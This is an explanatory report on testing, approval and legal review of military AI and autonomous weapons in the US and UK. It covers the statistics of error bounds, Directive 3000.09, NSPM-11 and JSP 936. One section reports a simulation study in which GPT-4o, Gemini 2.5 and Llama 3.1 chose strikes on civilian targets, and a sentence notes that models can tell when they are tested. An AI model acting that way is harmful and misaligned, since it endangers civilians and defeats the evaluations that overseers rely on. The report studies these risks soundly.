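The munition could earn a Medium rating only if its operators missed fewer than 1 in 20,000 of the software's errors. To demonstrate that, testers would have to show them about 60,000 errors and see them catch every one. At one error a minute for eight hours a day, this would take 125 days. Operators who spent months looking at nothing but errors would probably not behave as they do in combat. If each trial were a live engagement, testing at ten a day would take more than 16 years.

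A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim to about 95,000. A system that meets the requirement can also easily fail the test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 60,000, a third of the rate the requirement allows, it would have only a 37% chance of completing 60,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 570,000.

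The formula also holds only if the trials are independent. Testers could extract 60,000 images from 600 drone videos, but 100 frames of the same truck on the same road are nearly the same test. If the program gets either all or none of the frames in a video right, there are only 600 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 20,000.

### When the evidence stops applying

A run of trials without a failure, like any measured error rate, applies only to the version of the software that was tested. The Pentagon now wants new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, so testers would have to run 2,000 trials a day to complete a new series of 60,000 in that time. A computer can easily do that with recorded images, but nobody could do it with aircraft or human operators.

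The old results still have some value. The September guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which start from earlier evidence and adjust it as new results come in. The weight that earlier evidence deserves depends on how similar the two versions are, which is partly a matter of judgement. Testers can at least run both versions on the same old cases and examine every answer that changed. This will catch new mistakes only on scenes that the old cases include.

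A large number of trials can hide weak evidence about terrain where the system was rarely tested. If only 60 of 60,000 failure-free trials took place in snow, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow is 3/60, or 5%. A unit in a snowy region would have evidence only that the system fails less than once in 20 engagements, rather than less than once in 20,000.

Testing every combination of conditions is impossible. The September guidebook lists weather, ground, buildings, traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions, and estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Testers can choose cases that cover interactions efficiently. Ten factors with four settings each produce more than a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings, such as snow together with a low sun. Those tests may still miss a failure that occurs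 only with snow, a low sun and a particular type of truck.

The formula is unreliable against deliberate enemy tricks because it assumes that conditions in the field resemble a random draw from the test conditions. If an enemy introduces a new kind of decoy after the trials, the system has never been tested against it, and the results are consistent with any failure rate against that decoy up to 100%. A red team can reduce this danger by finding the decoy first, but if it finds none, that mostly reflects the team's skill and how much time it had.

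### What simulation can and cannot replace

The September guidebook describes a trade-off between covering many situations and representing each one accurately. Simulators can run huge numbers of cases because they simplify the world. Exercises with real equipment are far more accurate, but they are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. The guidebook therefore recommends alternating between the two. Testers run a large batch of simulated cases, set aside those that the system always passes or always fails, and use their live trials to test the uncertain ones. If the live results differ from the simulation, they correct the simulator and run the batch again.

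Simulation is a good way to find faults. It is much less effective at proving that dangerous errors are rare, because the simulator could be wrong. The real failure rate cannot exceed the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the system fails in reality after passing the same case in simulation. Testers can only measure the second rate by running the same cases live. If they run 300 live trials and see no such mismatch, the mismatch rate could still be about 1%. Even after a billion simulated runs without a failure, they could only conclude that the real failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

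Simulation can replace live trials that would be too dangerous, such as flying a drone at a crowd to see whether it turns away. It can also compare two software versions fairly, since both can be tested under identical conditions. But it cannot reproduce a sensor fault that its programmers don't know about, and a simulated operator is a poor guide to how a real one will respond when tired and frightened.

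### Language models in simulated wars

Testing a language model's military advice is harder than testing image recognition, because a planning question often has no single correct answer. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, instead counted choices that conflict with the law of war. Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in a simulated air war between six unnamed countries. In each run, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as power plants, and five on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals.

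Each model played 30 runs, ten in each of three regional settings. All three models attacked civilian targets.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian target attacked | Average attacks on civilian targets per run (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

The region made no significant difference to these attacks. How far the simulation had run mattered more. Drinkall gave each civilian or mixed-use target a casualty figure, such as 210 for a hospital, based on three real attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test of only a few turns would have made the models look safer.

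The unit of counting matters here, as it did on the risk matrix. Six countries making three choices per turn for 14 turns produce up to 252 choices per run. Llama's 3.47 attacks per run are about 1.4% of that maximum, and Gemini's 0.90 are about 0.4%. An officer who asks for one suggestion would want to know the rate per choice, while a headquarters that uses the model throughout a campaign would care more about the rate per run.

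The sample is also small. Gemini attacked a civilian target in 5 of 30 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 6% and 35%. Even 30 runs without such an attack could not have ruled out a rate of 1 in 10. The difference between Gemini and Llama is convincing, but the data do not clearly show a difference between GPT-4o and Gemini. Drinkall reasonably concludes that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

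The experiment does not show how often a model would recommend an unlawful attack in a real headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu, in which half the options were strikes, may have encouraged aggression, and that the simulation leaves out random events and uncertain information. The experiment did not compare the models with human players, so the results cannot show whether officers would have chosen better. The models were public versions without military training, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.

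Such benchmarks also leave out the person who receives the advice. A model that suggests one unlawful strike in 100 might do little harm if its users always recognise that strike, but a great deal if they approve most suggestions within seconds. Counting bad strikes also misses less obvious errors, such as a summary of a radar target that omits the clinic beside it. As the previous section noted, models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which is another reason to be cautious about a good score.

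In early 2026, the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies began looking for better tools, asking companies for a common system to evaluate AI models. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the system should test models working with people, test them carrying out tasks as agents, and deliberately attack them. Tests with people would address the largest omission in Drinkall's design if the participants resemble real staff officers.

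### The dispute over speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) argued that redundant work there was affecting the military's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A January 2026 memo, which Courtney quotes, went further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

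The argument behind this is serious. While a useful weapon is in testing, troops have to fight with something worse, and test reports don't include the resulting deaths. A Ukrainian unit whose drones keep losing their radio link might sensibly accept an imperfect autonomous one. But there is little public evidence that operational tests cause much of the delay. Courtney's clearest figure is that security approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. That is a different procedure, and a smaller test office would probably do little to shorten it.

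Defenders of testing point to weapons that failed in combat. *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents* (2026), from the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites the M16 rifle, which troops received without adequate testing before Congress created the testing office in 1983. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that after the cuts the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in unfamiliar fields. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Scanlon adds that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects in one fast-track category.

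Specialist oversight of AI is also understaffed. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Heidy Khlaaf, whose work on risk assessment is discussed in the previous section, told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies allowed (*Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

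This evidence is limited too, because the M16 contained no software and GAO reported warnings from staff rather than a count of failed weapons. But it is somewhat stronger than the case for the cuts. GAO documented a loss of capacity, while nobody has shown publicly that the office was holding back many good weapons.

Outsiders will now find it harder to settle the question. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's weapons testing office (DOT&E) removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, a step the Pentagon described as a security measure. Two members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). A watchdog group found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website in mid-August and published its own copies.

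Testing can also become faster without becoming weaker. In a separate review, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated short cycles and make more use of digital copies of weapons. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, proposes building continuous benchmarks into military testing, which would suit models that change every few months. Such automated tests could check each new version within days, leaving the scarce live trials for cases where it behaves differently from the previous one.

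## The American approval rules for autonomous weapons and AI

After the tests, American officials follow Directive 3000.09 to decide whether an autonomous weapon is good enough to use. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one available to the public.

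The directive is mainly a safety rule and was never meant to keep machines out of decisions to kill. Its original aim, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012, was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks that damage people or objects the commander did not mean to target.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

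The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can attack without further human action. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A 2026 Senate bill defines the term in nearly the same words.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, and may steer the missile at the end of its flight, as long as a person chooses the target. Some "fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, although they find the target only after launch. Their crews must follow procedures that make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

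The 2023 directive explains how to get approval for weapons that attack without further human action, so it does not require a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves each attack before it happens. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Many people nevertheless believe that it requires a human in the loop, and the Pentagon has encouraged this belief. One of its officials told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

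The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. If the commander launches 50 munitions, that one decision may cover 50 attacks on vehicles that nobody has looked at individually.

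This flexibility makes sense because the crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and could lose the ship if they needed separate approval for each interception. But "appropriate" sets no minimum that a reviewer can measure a weapon against, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon without either misreading the text. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the requirement has lacked a clear definition.

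### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they reach troops. Small differences in design or purpose can determine whether a weapon needs this review. The table compares the munition from the earlier sections, which searches for armoured vehicles, with some other weapons.

| Design | Category | Senior review? |
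|---|---|---|
| An operator picks each vehicle and the software guides the munition to it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same, but the munition picks its own target if it loses the radio link | Autonomous | Yes |
| The munition finds and attacks vehicles, and an operator can call it off | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| A gun shoots down missiles and drones attacking a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous, for local defence | No |
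| A device finds enemy drones by itself and jams their radios | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |

The second row matters in a war like the one in Ukraine, where jamming is common. The directive requires semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to choose new targets when communications fail. An army that wants its drones to choose new targets after losing communications must therefore put them through senior review.

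The exemption for local defence covers staffed bases, crewed ships and vehicles, and uncrewed vehicles on operations. It applies only to weapons that attack objects, not people. Militaries have used such weapons for decades, and an incoming missile is usually easier to identify than a truck in a village. Fatal errors can still happen. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in the Iraq war misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but the three senior officials do not have to examine them.

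The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that is not a weapon system. Maven and similar decision-support systems are therefore not subject to this review, even though they can influence far more strikes than any single munition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions instead. CSIS's wider definition would bring targeting software under review, but it could also give three busy officials a long list of programs to review, and every software update would add to it. A separate rule for decision support, with reviewers closer to the work, might be more practical.

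### One munition's route through the review

Suppose the Army wants a munition that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them without a radio link. This is an autonomous weapon, and no exemption applies.

Before formal development, the Army has to satisfy the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check whether the design allows for appropriate human judgment and whether the munition will stay within the time and area its commander intends. If the commander sends it to a 10-kilometre square for an hour and it can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or get further instructions. This munition has no radio link, so it would have to end the attack. The Army also needs a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review.

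The 2023 revision made this procedure easier to follow. It added a full-page flowchart and a working group to help programmes through the review, but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The flowchart would help the Army's engineers find out early whether a planned feature turns a semi-autonomous munition into an autonomous one.

Once the munition exists, the Army must return to the senior officials before fielding it. At this stage, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The Army must provide test results rather than plans, and the tests must cover realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to defeat the system. It must also show that operators are trained and can understand the controls, that the system has safeguards against tampering, and that lawyers have completed their review.

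The directive does not set a maximum error rate. The officials may approve the munition whether it misidentifies 1 target in 1,000 or 1 in 100. If it fails in 1 of 10 engagements over snow-covered villages, they could send it back for more work or approve it only for other terrain. Like the risk matrix, the procedure ensures that someone senior makes the decision, but it does not determine what they decide.

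The munition may need another review if its software, targets or operating environment change substantially. Retraining can also require new tests. The rule is sensible, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial. The programme's engineers are likely to notice a change first, and they have an interest in calling it minor.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the reviewers apply these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. An ally can read the procedure, but without private access it doesn't know how many weapons, if any, have failed the review.

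### Waivers, and what Congress hears

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. If a war began while the Army's munition was still in testing, the Army could ask for a waiver to field it early.

Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 now requires the Pentagon to report these waivers to the congressional defence committees, with a description of the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Institute for Law & AI counts this among the act's most important AI provisions. The section does not give Congress the power to veto a waiver.

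Two earlier defence acts also require the Pentagon to inform Congress. The 2024 act requires it to notify the committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Congress may therefore know much more than the public about how the approval system works.

The waiver report doesn't cover weapons that never needed a review. If the Army described its munition as semi-autonomous because an operator chooses a "target group" before launch, the munition would need neither approval nor a waiver. Three tanks that the operator has seen on a screen would count as a target group and every armoured vehicle in a 10-kilometre square would not, but there are many cases in between. If the Army wrongly classified the munition as semi-autonomous, the waiver report to Congress would omit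 it.

### Ethical principles and prohibited uses

The Pentagon also has more general rules that cover every kind of military AI. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit.
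- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and its safety and effectiveness are tested within them.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

A June 2022 strategy assigned particular offices tasks for carrying out these principles, such as training staff and adding responsible-AI requirements to purchasing. A toolkit followed in late 2023, with questions and assessment tools for each stage of a project. The toolkit could prompt the munition's engineers to record which countries their training images came from, long before testers took the weapon to a snow-covered village. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also added consistency with the principles to the review of weapons that use AI. There was no comparable approval by senior officials for a logistics program or a targeting tool.

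President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. Its accompanying risk framework prohibited some uses of AI in national security and imposed minimum safeguards on "high-impact" ones, including risk assessments, realistic testing and training for operators. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards in writing.

Some of the prohibitions protected civil liberties. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. Two others applied directly to military decisions. Agencies could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw the estimate. They also could not remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. American policy therefore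 did contain the human-in-the-loop requirement that people often attribute to Directive 3000.09, but only for nuclear weapons and in a different document.

### The change of priorities in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made speed the priority, accepting the risk of "imperfect alignment" and setting the 30-day target for new commercial models. It created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. It also required the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, which contributed to the dispute covered by the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

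Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board's power could in principle extend to it. That would be hard to reconcile with the directive's own rule that only the deputy secretary can grant a waiver. Whoever granted a waiver, the board could not cancel the duty to report it to Congress, because a statute imposes that duty.

On 5 June, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and ordered several new documents.

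| Document | Deadline | Public text by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | None found |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | None found |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October | None found |
| Standard TEVV methods | 3 October | None found |

Officials may have met the deadlines even though the texts are not public. White House officials review the strategy and the testing methods before publication, and the memorandum requires publication of the testing methods only "where appropriate". It also orders a classified annex. The reviews required by the 2023 directive presumably still apply until the Pentagon replaces it.

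Rescinding NSM-25 probably leaves a larger gap in the rules for decision support than in those for weapons. New munitions still go through the directive's review. Software that estimates civilian casualties does not, and the specific rule for it in NSM-25 is gone, though testing manuals and the law of war still apply. For nuclear weapons, the 2025 defence act includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision.

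NSPM-11 gives some indication of what the new directive might contain. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It also makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It does not contain the phrase "human judgment", and its only reference to human oversight is a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it. The Pentagon could therefore comply with the memorandum whether it kept its old requirement for human judgment or replaced it with controllability. Replacing it would be a real change, because an operator who can stop a weapon after its first mistake has control without having judged the first target.

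The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive, which CSIS points out is its first fixed revision cycle. Regular reviews make sense for technology that changes this fast. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy may be outdated six months after it appears. But a weapon can take several years to develop, so a manufacturer might begin under one set of rules and seek approval under another. An ally that copied the American rules would face the same problem.

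### The case for speed and the case against

In NSPM-11, the administration first argues that competitors continued to field AI and autonomous weapons while earlier American governments "imposed undue bureaucracy" on their own forces. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and criticises its "ideological mandates". NSPM-11 also claims that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. If this is true of a particular system, delaying it leads to civilian deaths as well as soldiers' deaths.

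This argument is strongest for tools whose errors are easy to notice and correct, such as a program that schedules repairs. It is harder to apply to Directive 3000.09, which prohibits no weapon, exempts common defensive systems and already allows waivers for urgent needs. The Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews, so there is little public evidence that they have delayed any useful weapon. Weakening them might therefore save very little time. If the administration has examples of harmful delay, publishing even a few would make its case much stronger.

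Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, argued for caution on mainly military grounds in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from causing friendly-fire deaths. He warned that an incident could lead another country to restrict American bases or overflights. That, he argued, would give an enemy a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing one. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse these risks. Vincent (2026) reported that Gallego copied the letter to the Pentagon's technology chief and to the general in charge of its autonomous warfare group.

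The Patriot losses of 2003 show that friendly fire is a real danger even when no enemy is trying to cause it. The objection to the deadline is less convincing, because officials are revising an existing 24-page document, and a careful team could do that in three months. The content of the changes matters more than the speed of the revision. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that work, but they also need a testing office to tell them which ones don't, and that office has lost most of its staff.

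Civil-liberties and human-rights groups object to the rules themselves as well as the pace. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argues that NSPM-11 pays lip service to constitutional rights and gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. That is a fair description, since the memorandum leaves most of the detail to later documents. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. On this view, restoring the old rules would not be enough, because a careful review can still end with approval for a machine that selects people as targets.

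### The attempt to write the rules into law

The Pentagon can withdraw a directive whenever it wants, so several members of Congress tried to put its main requirements into law. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Slotkin (2026) presented a bill that would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June, according to Just Security. A bipartisan House bill followed in July, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Don Beyer, one of the House bill's backers, argued that no machine should have the power "to decide to kill a human being on its own".

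The most important attempt was in the Senate's draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished work on it on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. By Liang's account, the draft would have made the directive's review process a legal requirement, so that the Pentagon could not remove it by issuing a new directive. It would also have required autonomous weapons to have:

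- supervision by human operators, with enough data to monitor the weapon;
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

Another provision would have prohibited AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The draft would also have created a repository to record failures and near misses. It still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

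NOTUS observed that the draft did not explain what appropriate human judgment would look like. The list does make the term more concrete, mostly by describing features of the weapon, but it doesn't specify what operators must know about a target or how much time they should have to examine it. The requirement for supervision could also be difficult to meet, because nobody can supervise the munition in the example, or take manual control of it, while it has no radio link. Under a strict reading, the Senate's rule would prohibit a weapon that the 2023 directive allows, though under a looser one it might require only that supervision be possible when the link works.

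The draft made the operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. Without more staff, the office could struggle to do the new work properly.

The House committee's shorter version required the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left it more freedom over the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the House draft for failing to strengthen human oversight. In the group's own poll, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Respondents could agree with that whether they want a person to approve every strike or would accept a commander's decision to launch.

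On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the version the House passed in July. Some of its provisions concern testing and autonomy. The research title of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and another on the availability of the testing office's annual reports, which the Pentagon took offline in July. Neither the procurement title nor the research title lists a general rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons. If the Senate's rules survived the negotiations, they are in a later part of the bill, and they will bind the Pentagon only if the bill becomes law.

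## How other armed forces manage AI risk

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, is the fullest published alternative to the American rules. It covers every military use of AI except low-risk everyday software such as search engines, predictive text and office assistants. A weapon, a targeting tool like Maven and a language model in a personnel office therefore all go through the same process.

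### Who approves a British system

Each large organisation within the ministry, such as the Army or the procurement agency, appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must make sure that the organisation assesses its AI projects properly and that a named person is responsible at each stage. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risks. Each year, each organisation's board sends a statement of ethical assurance to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The statement is backed by evidence that an auditor can examine.

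Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating on a five-step scale from Minor to Critical, based on the likelihood and impact of harm. The organisation itself can approve Minor and Moderate risks. Major risks go to a body that oversees the whole ministry, such as its investment committee. Critical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary or, by exception, to ministers.

Britain gives weapons special attention, but they go to the top of the ministry only if their risk rating is high enough. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, the need for senior review depends on what the weapon does. In Britain, a dangerous targeting tool also goes to senior officials, even though it is not a weapon. The weakness of this approach is that the rating describes the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. If the British Army wanted the munition from the earlier sections and assumed that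 operators would catch 95% of its errors, it could get a lower rating, and approval from a less senior official, before anyone had shown that operators catch that many.

The public text also gives no percentages for its levels of likelihood. The detailed method is in Part 2 of the directive, which the ministry does not appear to have released. An ally can therefore see that a British system is rated Moderate without knowing what the assessors meant by it.

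### What the team must document and test

For the munition, a British team would have to record:

- the conditions in which it should work, such as daylight and open country;
- its performance targets in those conditions, with evidence that it meets them;
- the hazards that AI adds, including those caused by bad data;
- the origin of the training and test data;
- the model's known errors and weaknesses, for anyone who wants to reuse it;
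- who is accountable in each setting, and how people exercise control there.

The team must also show that the munition behaves safely outside its intended conditions. For example, a munition designed for open country might have to break off its attack when it detects snow. A separate team verifies the model on data the developers have not used. After retraining, testers must check the old abilities as well as the new ones.

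Where AI replaces a person or an older program, the directive lets a team argue that the risk is no greater than before. The comparison is sensible because human gunners misidentify vehicles too, but it requires a human error rate measured in the same conditions, which few armies are likely to have. Average error rates can also hide the risk that a thousand munitions with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas human gunners' mistakes differ from one another.

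The directive does not list prohibited systems. The ministry believes that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and that most concepts could be made acceptable with enough care. The directive does require staff to reject AI whose behaviour is too uncertain, and to halt a system that is causing severe harm. Even with these limits, an outsider cannot predict which weapons Britain would refuse to build.

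### What Britain has put into practice

In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence called the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. A year later, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised statements from the new senior officers. Seventeen organisations had appointed one, including the Army and the maker of Britain's nuclear warheads. More than half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics, and a minority had not started using AI.

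The report describes implementation as being at "a formative stage". The officers all said that their greatest difficulty was a shortage of qualified people. They do not test or certify systems themselves, and some rely on technical experts whose main job is something else. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, because without them they risked duplicating each other's work and frustrating suppliers.

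The report concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is hard to check without figures for how many systems the organisations rated, sent to senior officials or stopped. The people responsible for the programme also wrote the assessment, so the problems they admit to are more convincing than the successes they claim.

According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the ministry's Defence AI Centre supplied some of the missing tools in a 2026 handbook. It has templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and "system cards", which record the same information for the whole system around the model. It also sets out when a team should refer a problem to someone more senior. Its chapter on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

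Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and found eight areas where they are hard to apply. These include managing evidence and understanding how people interact with the AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) adds that the ministry needs contracts that better suit how AI works. For example, a duty to monitor a model after delivery achieves little if the supplier has not agreed to provide the data.

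Even simple duties can be hard to enforce. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires documents produced with AI to disclose it, unless the tool falls outside the policy's scope. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported from a freedom of information request that the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify the output. This makes it difficult for the ministry to check compliance, though it does not prove that staff are breaking the rule.

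Outside critics want stronger limits on Britain's military AI. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, objects to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) argues for guardrails as a new government expands its plans for military AI. The officers' report suggests that more rules would not be enough, because Britain lacks the people to carry out the existing ones.

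### How a legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, or a new means or method of warfare. The article does not prescribe a procedure, but a reviewer would typically take these steps:

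1. Decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and establish how the armed forces expect to use it.
2. Check whether a treaty specifically prohibits it, as one does for blinding laser weapons.
3. Apply the general prohibitions. A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering or be indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. There is also a rule against widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
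4. Decide whether the weapon would be lawful only in some circumstances, and set conditions on its use.
5. Record the conclusion, and repeat the review if the weapon or its intended use changes.

The munition would pass most of these steps easily, because no treaty specifically prohibits it and its warhead is an ordinary explosive. It is harder to judge whether it is indiscriminate. The reviewer can look up how far artillery shells usually land from the aiming point, but has to predict what the munition's software will recognise as a target in places where it has not been trained or tested.

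Suppose a munition's error rate is 1 in 1,000 in open desert and 1 in 10 over snow-covered villages. The law does not specify the error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, so the legal reviewer must decide what is acceptable. A careful reviewer might approve the munition only for use in the desert. But if testers never tried it over snow-covered villages, the reviewer would not know to restrict it. Even after a perfect review, commanders would still have to judge whether each attack was proportionate.

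Approval becomes less reliable once the software changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which counts autonomous weapons as AI agents, observes that such agents can change through learning and act in ways their deployers did not foresee. A substantial change would therefore call for another review, which could require a lot of testing. By the calculation in the section on testing, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000. If the programme updated the munition every month, they would have to run about 100 trials a day.

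As a compromise, the reviewer could approve a set of conditions and tests as well as a particular version. A retrained model that passed the same tests would need only a short legal check, while a new target type or region would require a full review. This would save time but could miss mistakes that the old tests do not cover. A munition that learns in the field is harder to accommodate, because it might become a different weapon between two attacks. The simplest solution is to freeze the model before deployment and return it to the testers for any retraining.

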